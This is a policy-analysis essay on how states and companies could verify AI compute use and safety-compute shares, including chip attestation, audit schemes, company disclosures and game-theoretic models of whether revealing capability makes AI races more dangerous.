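Chips could provide the most detailed evidence. With *secure boot*, a chip starts only with approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of everything the chip runs. *Confidential computing* lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing one another's contributions. Leading chips, including NVIDIA's H100, already have such features. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have used some of them in a trial of confidential safety tests.

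Harack and colleagues think states could quickly use the existing features to monitor an important share of the world's AI compute. But Baker and colleagues consider the security of current chips, and probably of the next generation, too weak to withstand a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own technologies of this kind and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate at the same price would cost about $600 billion.

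### Large training runs, small runs and inference

All these methods work better for large training runs than for small ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, almost the whole month's capacity of the 100,000-chip data centre. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1% of that capacity. Accounts accurate to within 5% would reveal the larger run but might miss the smaller one.

Baker and colleagues limit their main conclusions to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, because much smaller projects can be hard to distinguish from measurement error when inspectors rely on samples. A large run also requires more money, electricity and staff, any of which may reveal it. A hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP use the same total compute as one run of 10^26, so inspectors who verified a state's total might still not know how many models it had trained.

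Inference is difficult to check for a different reason. A training run produces a model, which inspectors can compare with the declared one. Once a state has that model, it can run copies in many places, each on relatively few chips. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring inference requires knowing about every copy. They suggest very strong security to keep the model from leaving a data centre, which inspectors would then watch closely. Inspectors could in principle re-run samples, but operators would have to store customers' sensitive questions and the model's answers, and make sure the model could reproduce those answers.

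If a report only has to show that some chips are not training a large model, limiting the connections between chips may be an easier way to check it. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits especially promising. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers, because a 500-token answer takes up only a few kilobytes. But groups that train one model together have to exchange updates for its parameters, and for a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of updates at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes. The slow connection would make this impractical, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. They would still have to make sure that nobody changed the connections.

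This approach is less useful for checking how a state says it divides its compute among training, inference and research. During reinforcement learning, which is part of training, a model generates attempts at tasks, and this is the same kind of calculation as answering customers. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that inspectors could reliably classify a chip's work from outside measurements such as power use if a state was trying to mislead them. Telling safety research from capabilities research would be harder still, because both may involve training and running the same models.

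### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal things that sensors can't, such as the existence of an undeclared data centre or the purpose of a project. Without any new technology, states could protect and reward employees who report violations, let inspectors interview staff, and continue to use their intelligence services.

The effectiveness of whistleblowing depends a lot on how many people know about a violation. If each of 200 people had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 98%. With 10 people, it would be only 18%. Real chances aren't independent, since a government can choose loyal staff or frighten all of them at once. Still, large projects are easier to detect partly because more people know about them.

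Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, while Harack and colleagues think they can support an agreement but shouldn't be its only support. Workers' silence is weak evidence of compliance where speaking to foreign inspectors is dangerous. A specific tip can still be very valuable, because inspectors then know where to look.

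Combining different kinds of evidence should help more than perfecting one. If three independent methods each had a 60% chance of detecting the same violation, at least one would detect it 94% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend six "layers": features in the chips, network devices, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The calculation doesn't hold if several methods share a weakness, such as covering only declared data centres.

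### What is ready

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Declared chips are where the state says | That there are no other chips | Under a year, with access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Satellites and power records | Where large data centres are | What the chips are doing | Available now, weak for small sites |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where a chip is | What it is doing | At least two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
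| Re-running samples | Declared training produced the declared model | That no other training took place | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Network devices | Declared work matches the traffic | Anything about secret sites | Pilots; estimates from months to three years |
| Attestation by the chip | Which code and data a chip used | Anything about chips without the feature | Exists on some chips, security in doubt |
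| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Possibly any violation | That there are no violations | Available now, reliability unclear |

The reports agree on many of these entries but draw different conclusions from them. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the technical methods need years of research, yet they think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon. Inspectors with enough physical access could make up for missing technology.

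Much of this difference arises because the two reports set different requirements for verification. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that an agreement may have to cover secret military and intelligence work without exposing it. In that case, a government could hardly let foreign inspectors walk around its data centres. If it were willing to, much simpler methods would be enough. At the extreme, inspectors could confirm that chips were switched off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort when other checks leave too much doubt.

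There is also a real disagreement about how quickly engineers could build devices that sit outside the AI chips. Harack and colleagues say that designing, building and installing them might take as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to three years is for a more demanding device, with a secure processor and an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. Even so, several months looks optimistic. Harack and colleagues themselves say that the cost and time of installing network devices on a large scale are unknown. (These are not fully independent opinions, since Scher is also an author of the Oxford report.)

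The pilots of 2026 are still small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering company's own test of network devices and re-running computations on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. A start-up, Lucid Computing, is testing other methods on racks of H100 chips, with a government-funded team that tries to defeat the methods and publishes their failures as well as their successes. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the field, but its description gives a fair idea of how much work remains to get from one rack to a country's data centres. Amodo also says that engineers need governments to decide which claims matter most. A device that can show a chip is only doing inference may be useless for showing which data went into a training run.

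Chinese and Western researchers have started to work on that question together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into concrete claims that each could check. They discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They write that the methods "vary in maturity" and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

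Both sides have to trust how the verification methods are developed, and better engineering alone can't secure that trust. A monitoring device designed in the US could work perfectly and still be unacceptable in a Chinese data centre, and vice versa. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin with a shared test site before either had to open its main data centres to the other.

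## Can a compute report show that a developer neglects safety?

Suppose two developers each report a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors confirm both figures. One also used 10^25 FLOP to test the model for dangerous behaviour and study how to correct it, while the other did no such work. Their reports look the same because tests and experiments are not part of the training run. To tell the two apart, a reader would need to know how each developer divides its compute.

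Counting rules can discourage safety work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls for standards that reduce opportunities for gaming and don't give developers a reason to skip measures that reduce risk. If the compute for such measures counts towards a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer that has used 9.8×10^25 FLOP will cross the threshold by using another 3×10^24 FLOP to make its model safer.

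Suppose developer A has 1,000,000 chips and uses 5% of them for safety work, while developer B has 250,000 chips and uses 10%.

| What they report | A | B | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chips | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | A has four times the compute |
| Share for safety | 5% | 10% | A gives safety less weight |
| Both | 50,000 chips for safety | 25,000 chips for safety | Both of the above, and that A still uses twice as many chips for safety |

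A compute report can show both a developer's capability and its neglect of safety if it gives total compute and the share used for safety. The shares show that Developer A gives safety less weight, which the totals don't show, but the totals are needed to see the gap in strength between the developers.

Leaving total compute out of a report protects a developer only if nobody can find the total elsewhere. Epoch AI can trace most frontier AI chips to their owners, so a rival could often work out the amount of compute behind a published share by multiplying the share by an outside estimate of the total.

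Even with both figures, it isn't obvious that A is the one neglecting safety. If the main task is to answer general questions, such as how models learn to deceive, A's 50,000 chips should get further than B's 25,000. If safety work has to grow with the number and size of the models a developer builds, the share is the fairer measure. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes in an economic model of an AI company that the share matters. In the model, half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

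speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

Under this formula, B learns 21% faster than A (1.21 versus 1). But if the formula uses the number of safety chips instead of the share, with B's 25,000 as the baseline, A learns 21% faster than B.

The safety share also depends on how many customers a developer has. Suppose A uses 75% of its chips to serve customers and 20% for capabilities research (work that makes its models more capable), while B uses 10% for customers and 80% for capabilities research. Both then have 200,000 capabilities chips. A has one safety chip for every four capabilities chips and B has one for every eight, so A now looks more careful. A useful report would therefore have to separate at least the chips used for safety, capabilities research and serving customers.

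### Dean and Larsen's scheme

Dean and Larsen give the most detailed design for such a report in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026). They want to verify that a company has slowed down, so they care most about the share of compute used for capabilities research.

A company would start by logging every workload, such as an experiment or a batch of customer requests, with its chip-hours, chip type, time and who started it. Research entries would include the code and datasets. Entries for customer requests would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later used the conversations for training. AI agents can also start research jobs, so the log would link each of those jobs to the agent that launched it.

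The company would then sort the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities, partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand. Work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work even if it also makes models safer. Capabilities work includes experimenting with better algorithms, producing training data, training stronger models, and running models internally to help with any of these. Dean and Larsen admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't do work with large benefits for capabilities under the non-capabilities label.

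Chips differ in speed, so the company has to convert their hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. If it runs non-capabilities research on 100,000 H100 chips and capabilities research on 100,000 newer chips that are 2.5 times as fast, non-capabilities research gets only 29% of the compute, even though it uses half the chips. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle because of repairs, spare chips or new equipment not yet in use.

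An outside auditor would check the results, and the company would publish them, perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure would include the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a fifth of the compute reported as non-capabilities were really for capabilities, a sample of 30 would almost certainly include some mislabelled work. If the share were a twentieth, the sample would have a 21% chance of missing it. The sample helps only if the descriptions are honest.

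Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures. Without pacing, capabilities research takes 66% of compute, including 2% for customer conversations that the company trains on. Serving the remaining customers takes 19%, classifiers that check for misuse take 4%, research that doesn't improve capabilities takes 4%, and 7% is idle. With pacing, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. Both examples give only percentages, so a reader couldn't tell how large the company is.

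The first example has no separate category for safety. The closest is research that doesn't improve capabilities, but it leaves out safety research that also improves them and can include work unrelated to safety. The scheme is therefore better at showing how much a company does to improve capabilities than how much it does to make its models safe.

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to get around it. They worry most about work done on compute outside the company's own accounts and about capabilities research reported as something else. Either can happen without a deliberate lie if everyone in the company knows which number has to fall. They estimate that with additional auditing measures the error could stay at about 6% even under such pressure, but companies have yet to adopt such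 a system.

If the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, the scheme would be accurate enough to verify a large slowdown. A company that declared 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. But the scheme wouldn't be accurate enough to compare the safety work of A and B. Their safety shares are only five percentage points apart, and 6% of A's compute is 60,000 chips, more than it uses for safety.

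Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the figures in documents that carry penalties for false reporting. They would start with the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires, and move to financial disclosures or stricter regulation as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully, to be sure they weren't lying. A state reporting to a rival faces no such penalty, so the rival would have to rely more on the audit.

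### What companies have promised and disclosed

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of controlling superintelligence. That amount was fixed, and if a company doubles its compute every year, 20% of the original amount is only 2.5% of its total three years later. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI didn't regularly report how much compute the team received, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was keeping the pledge.

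Anthropic has since reported that safety took about 6% of its research compute in a sample week in July, and 12% of the compute for research done by AI itself, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report from September 2026. Anthropic called the numbers conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow, alongside how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who would come from several organisations and monitor these measures.

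The 6% is a share of research compute, so it isn't directly comparable with A's 5% of total compute. According to Gan, Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least 73% therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If all of that 73% had been research, the safety share of total compute would be about 4.4%.

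That is low compared with the share called for in a 2024 article by Bengio and colleagues, which Gan cites. The article asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. But budgets include salaries, and a company may devote a larger share of its staff's time than of its computing power to safety. One week is also a small sample, since a large experiment could easily double the figure in one week and be over by the next.

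Gan points out that the 6% relies on best-effort labels. The filing also says Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so the company may not yet keep the records an auditor would need. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment. It rates the feasibility of measuring how companies distribute their compute as moderate to high, because they probably track it closely to manage costs and plan their infrastructure. According to the paper, the main difficulty is likely to be sorting the uses into categories. The United Nations brief likewise lists the amount and allocation of compute among what can be verified now or soon, but the purpose of a training run is much harder to verify than the fact that a chip was training a model.

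Public estimates for other companies give only the share for research as a whole. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. This fall might mean that OpenAI was being more cautious, or just that it had more customers. No government requires companies to report safety compute separately, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September doesn't set an amount of compute for safety.

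### What a safety share misses

A developer can do a lot for safety with very little compute. It can improve its security, limit who may use a model, protect employees who raise concerns, or delay a release. Anthropic says in its filing that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up with capabilities. A delay doesn't raise the share of compute spent on safety, even though it may do more good than many experiments. Developers do need a lot of compute for some safety work, such as training large models to study how they misbehave, or having one AI monitor another.

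In Gan's formula, raising the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it from 5% to 20% speeds it up by half. Gan chose these returns as plausible assumptions rather than estimating them from data. If they are roughly right, two developers may learn at similar speeds even when one has twice the safety share of the other.

A careful developer may also spend heavily on safety at first and then cut back, because safety knowledge acquired early protects everything that comes later. Gan compares two safety plans that take the same amount of service away from customers. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate programming, and it assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development continues at full speed with a constant safety share of 5%. A constant share of 14.8% reduces that chance to 58%, while a share of 25.8% at first and 5% afterwards reduces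 it to 52%. A rival that saw only a late report on the second plan would find a safety share of 5% and might take it for neglect. The probabilities come from one assumed scenario, but the point about timing doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Work that serves both safety and capabilities is also hard to classify. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Suppose 6% of a company's research is almost purely for safety, 20% is for both, and 74% is for capabilities. The company could honestly report a safety share of 6% or 26%, depending on how it counts the mixed work. Anthropic counts work that serves both equally as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen would also count work that is mainly about safety but noticeably benefits capabilities. Under their rule, Anthropic's 6% safety share might well be lower.

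The side effects of safety research matter more when there is less capabilities research. In one of Gan's simulations, a unit of compute spent on safety advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit spent on capabilities research. With half of all compute going to capabilities research and 14.5% to safety, this raises the chance of catastrophe only from 58.1% to 58.7%. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the same ratio for a much stricter rule, under which companies may spend only 5% of their compute on capabilities research and must spend 25% on safety. The safety work then advances capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capabilities research would, which doubles the effective amount.

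Relabelling is worse because it adds no safety work. If a developer moves a tenth of its total compute from "capabilities" to "safety" in its accounts without changing any project, its safety share may rise from 5% to 15%. Developers have more reason to do this if other states reward a high share or punish a low one. An auditor can look at the code, but often only someone who knows the research well can judge whether a project serves safety, and most such people work for the companies.

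A low share of compute for safety is a reason to ask questions, but by itself it is weak evidence of neglect. A high share is even weaker evidence of care, because a developer can easily inflate it. The reports are more useful if a developer publishes them for years under the same rules. If the share for capabilities research rises from 40% to 70% while safety research and the checks on new models shrink, the change would be hard to explain by definitions alone. To judge whether the safety work was any good, an outsider would still have to look at the research and test the models.

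### Publishing the research and moving the chips

To avoid most arguments about what counts as safety research, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies be required to publish the results and code from the compute they report as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used that compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to mislabel the work. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the company had published it.

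If researchers have to publish their code, they may avoid using a company's best models and methods, and their safety research may become less relevant to those models. The group would therefore start with a low minimum for safety research, such as 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies used all of it to advance capabilities. It would raise the minimum towards 25% only if the work seemed to help safety without advancing capabilities too much. Auditors could let researchers withhold specific details, but would make sure that companies published any progress on capabilities.

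The proposal is for American companies, although the group considers it promising for an international agreement too. Publication would have a further drawback between states, because useful work published by an American company would help Chinese developers as well as American ones. The US government might object even if the company didn't.

The group would also require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers. With 25% for safety, that leaves 5% for capabilities research. Companies could not train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either would let work for customers contribute to new models. Under these minimums, A would have 50,000 chips for capabilities research and B would have 12,500. Both would slow down, but A would keep its fourfold advantage. The group sees a weakness in fixed shares because most of the extra time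 they gain comes while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when the risks are greater.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, propose something similar, but they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the costs. They would prepare for a slowdown now and carry it out only if automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk. The Institute for Progress proposes using incentives at that point to move compute and talent either to running existing models and building new applications, or to making further automation safer by improving the models or society's defences. Companies would lose less revenue than if they had to switch off their chips, since the chips would stay in use either way.

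A government would need some account of how companies divided their compute to tell whether they had responded to these incentives. But Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress require disclosure only about risk management, including safety incidents, protections for whistleblowers and the documents that describe how a model should behave. They recommend that companies voluntarily share information about the science of AI progress and how far they have automated their own research. A breakdown of compute would probably be voluntary too, since *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats it mainly as a sign of automation. If a company uses more compute to run its own AI agents and less to serve customers, for example, AI may be doing more of its research.

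They generally prefer publication to confidential reports because outside experts could then check and use the information. They think leading companies in the US and China already understand most industry-wide technical trends, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. The exception is some details of new breakthroughs, which they think may be suitable only for the US government. The argument that companies already know this information is more convincing for industry-wide trends than for a single company's plans. Competitors may know how much compute a typical company uses for research without knowing that a particular company has just doubled its amount.

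Anthropic has already had to decide how much to reveal. It let METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed many details from the published version. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A breakdown of compute reveals much less than a description of research methods, but a competitor who saw Anthropic move many chips from customers to capabilities research would still learn that it was trying to speed up.

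## When does revealing capability make a race more dangerous?

Mathematical models of races can help show whether a government that learns how much compute its rival has will become more careful or more reckless. In these models, competitors can move faster by giving up safety, and a disaster would harm all of them. Researchers compare how much safety the competitors give up when they know each other's strength and when they don't.

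### A race that the strongest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, there is a disaster.

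A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − η, where η is enmity. At η = 0 the team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at η = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

μ is the most that teams can differ in strength, on a scale where complete safety sets a team back by 1. If μ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up slightly more than a tenth of its safety. If μ is 5, reducing safety rarely changes who wins.

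Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own, a result they called "the curse of too much information". Whether it was better for teams to know each other's capabilities or only their own depended on μ and η. They suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when both are low, and to keep it private when either is higher.

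### Adding luck

In that model the best score always wins, although real research involves a good deal of luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state's performance k is its capability x minus its safety s:

k = x − s

The probability that state 1 wins depends on both performances:

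P(1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here m is decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The payoffs are also the same as before, so state 1 can expect:

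payoff = s₁ × P(1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × P(2 wins)

A state that lowers its safety is more likely to win, but winning is worth less because the technology is more likely to fail disastrously. Emery-Xu and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the pair of choices at which neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

### What the states know

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for three situations. Two of the solutions use F(c), the probability that a randomly chosen rival's capability, adjusted for luck in the contest, is below c.

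**Unknown capability.** Neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, so both choose the same safety:

s = min(1, μ / (2η × [F(μ) − F(0)]))

Without luck, the term in square brackets equals 1, so s = μ/(2η). At μ = 1 and η = 0.9, both states choose a safety level of 56%.

**Private capability.** Each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. A stronger state chooses more safety, because it is likely to win anyway:

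s(x) = min(1, ∫F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η), with the integral running from −∞ to x

If luck plays no role, a state with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. At η = 0.9, a state with a capability of 0.1 chooses 5% safety, and one with a capability of 1 chooses 53%.

**Public capability.** Both states know both capabilities, and their choices depend on the gap between them. There is no simple general formula, but when the states are equally capable, it follows from the payoffs that each chooses a safety of 2/(mη), or 1 if that is lower. Each gives up more safety to get ahead when a small lead wins more reliably (higher m). At η = 0.9, safety is 74% at m = 3, 37% at m = 6 and 11% at m = 20.

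States are safest when they don't know their own strength. A state that gives up some safety suffers for it only if it wins, because otherwise the outcome depends on its rival's safety. A state that knows it is weak is unlikely to win, so it has little to lose by cutting safety. A state that knows neither side's strength has to assume it will win half the time, so the same cut is much more likely to harm it.

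Knowing their own capability also makes strong states less safe, because it brings states' performances closer together. Stronger states use more of their advantage for safety, so at η = 0.9 and without luck, a 0.1 difference in capability becomes a difference of only 0.047 in performance. By cutting safety slightly, a state can then overtake about twice as many possible rivals as it could if capability were unknown. At μ = 1, even the strongest state chooses 53% safety, less than the 56% that every state chooses when capability is unknown.

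Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to this state of ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Reporting rules can do little to restore that ignorance. A government can count its own country's chips whether or not it tells anyone else, so a compute report mainly moves a race from one where each side knows only its own capability towards one where every side knows everyone's.

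### Close rivals and distant rivals

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the follower has little chance of catching up and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. But if they discover they are close, they cut back on safety to get ahead. If capabilities stay private, neither effect occurs, and most of the danger comes from races between two weak states that each suspect they are behind.

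Decisiveness (m) determines which effect is larger. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the average risk of disaster at μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. The race was safer with public capability when m was below about 6, and with private capability when m was higher. As m approached zero, the risk disappeared in both cases because giving up safety no longer helped a state win.

Luck affects safety choices more when rivals know each other's capability, because close rivals can then adjust to each other very precisely. If luck plays no part in the contest, each can gain a great deal from a tiny cut in safety. If luck plays even a small part, the same cut barely changes the odds of winning, so both quickly become more careful. Rivals that don't know each other's capability usually end up further apart in performance, so a little luck changes their decisions less.

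### The race without luck

When luck plays no part, the public case does have a simple solution:

leader's safety = min(1, gap/η)

follower's safety = (1 − η) × min(1, gap/η)

Suppose that η is 0.9, the leader's capability is 0.45 higher, and the leader chooses 50% safety. The follower could match the leader's performance with 5% safety and win with slightly less, but that win would be worth less than 0.05. Losing is worth 0.05, because the leader's technology works half the time and the follower values that outcome at 0.1. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 60% safety, the follower could win with almost 15%, which would be worth more than the 0.06 it could expect from losing. With a lead of 0.45, the leader can therefore choose at most 50% safety without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

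The table shows the model's results for three gaps at η = 0.9. The figures are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in either paper.

| Gap in capability | Disaster risk at m = 3 | At m = 6 | Without luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 62% | 89% |
| 0.45 | 18% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 17% | 0% |

Without luck, the danger depends almost entirely on the capability gap the states discover. With luck, at m = 3, the gap matters much less, and even close rivals stay fairly safe. But luck makes races between distant rivals more dangerous, because a trailing state that neglects safety sometimes wins.

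A government deciding whether to support a reporting rule may not know in advance what the reports will show. It therefore needs the average risk over all the gaps that might turn up. Without luck, and for μ between η and 1 + η, the averages are:

public risk = η/μ − η²/(3μ²)

private risk = 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η))

Above 1 + η, the strongest states reach full safety even with private capability, and the private risk becomes (1 + η)²/(3μ²). (Armstrong and colleagues print a different private formula for low μ, but it doesn't match the integral they derive it from.) These are the results at η = 0.9, again calculated for this example:

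| μ | Unknown capability | Private capability | Public capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 1.9 | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Public capability is slightly safer than private capability at μ = 1 but clearly more dangerous at μ = 1.9. As μ rises, some leaders get so far ahead that they are completely safe, and a larger lead can't reduce the risk further. At μ = 1.9, 28% of pairs are at least 0.9 apart and run no risk. But in 22% of pairs, the rivals are so close that the risk is above 75%. With private capability, the risk is that high only if both states are weak, which happens in 6% of pairs.

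At μ = 1.44, the value Emery-Xu and colleagues chose, the two risks are almost identical. The extra danger from public capability that appears above m = 6 must therefore nearly disappear when luck plays no part. This is consistent with their remark that the public risk falls slightly once m is above 20. The crossing point of 6 applies to one particular choice of μ and η, so it is not a general rule for when to disclose.

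Enmity also changes the comparison. If η is 0.5 instead of 0.9, making capability public lowers the risk at μ = 1 from 56% to 42%, and secrecy is safer only when μ exceeds about 1.67. Two governments that could accept each other's success therefore have much more to gain from openness than two that see the other's victory as a catastrophe.

Agreements can also change enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model of Armstrong and colleagues to study a promise by AI companies to donate part of any enormous profits. Losing matters less if the winner gives away much of the prize. Suppose the winner gives away half, and companies dislike the donation going to the chosen causes 40% as much as they would dislike a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 0.9 to 0.56, and a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses 80% safety instead of 50%. Bova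 and colleagues also found that companies would often have more reason to join such a scheme after learning each other's capabilities.

### What this means for compute reports

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology extends an existing one or a race is in its final stages, and low in new fields, where nobody knows which ideas will work. They don't apply this to compute reports, but their reasoning suggests that the danger of such reports depends on how predictable AI progress is. If a developer can reliably get ahead by training a larger model with known methods, a small lead in compute is valuable, and reports that reveal a close race are dangerous. The same reports are less likely to make either side cut corners if the next advance depends on an unpredictable discovery, because a small lead is then worth less.

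Scaling laws make some progress predictable from compute, but Mertens and colleagues found that developers with similar compute can differ greatly in efficiency. Developers that report similar compute may therefore not be close in capability, which makes a close race in reported compute less alarming. A lead in reported compute is also less reassuring, because a rival with half the compute might have better methods.

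Decisiveness could also rise over time. If AI systems do most AI research, a developer may be able to turn chips into progress more reliably than when progress depended on a few people having good ideas. A reporting rule that is fairly harmless today could then become more dangerous, even if the reports didn't change. This is speculative, because automated research might also produce sudden breakthroughs that make a lead less secure.

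Whether a race counts as close depends on how much safety slows a project down. In the model, complete safety reduces performance by one unit. Suppose performance is measured in months of progress and one state is six months ahead, about the lead that Scher and colleagues attributed to the US over China. If complete safety would delay a project by three months, the leader can adopt it fully and stay ahead. If it would take a year, the gap is 0.5 units, and with η at 0.9 and no luck the risk is 44%. If it would take five years, the gap is only 0.1 and the risk is 89%. The same compute report could therefore make one race safer and another more dangerous, and safety methods that cause less delay would make disclosure less dangerous.

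Nobody has measured m for AI, but the same conversion makes it easier to picture. If complete safety delays a state by a year, m = 6 means that a state whose performance is five weeks ahead, after accounting for its safety work, has a 65% chance of winning, and one that is six months ahead has a 95% chance. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether AI is that decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about fast and certain progress can be harmful, because states that believe a race is decisive will take more risks. Their example, in 2023, was the excitement about large language models. That example looks less convincing after three more years of rapid progress.

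### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four Cold War races. These examples help explain the mechanism, but none of them is a clean test of it.

During the missile gap of the late 1950s, the US didn't know how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The US built up its own force in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race in which the US took risks because it believed it was far behind, and suggest that credible disclosure could have prevented it.

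The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. By 1965 the US had more than 1,000 missiles, so most of the expansion came after it discovered it was ahead. The explanation also differs between versions of the paper. In the published version, Soviet leaders exaggerated, hoping the US would give up. In a working version from August 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead in capability and therefore developed missiles more slowly. If the same events can support both accounts, they are weak evidence for choosing between them.

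Emery-Xu and colleagues use *Sputnik* as their example of a close race that became public. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, the US had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. Afterwards he put more effort into the American project, which had a failed launch in December and reached orbit in early 1958. Their model would predict this reaction between close rivals. But the launch also humiliated the US in public, and the model does not account for prestige. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the space race was probably less dangerous overall than other technology races.

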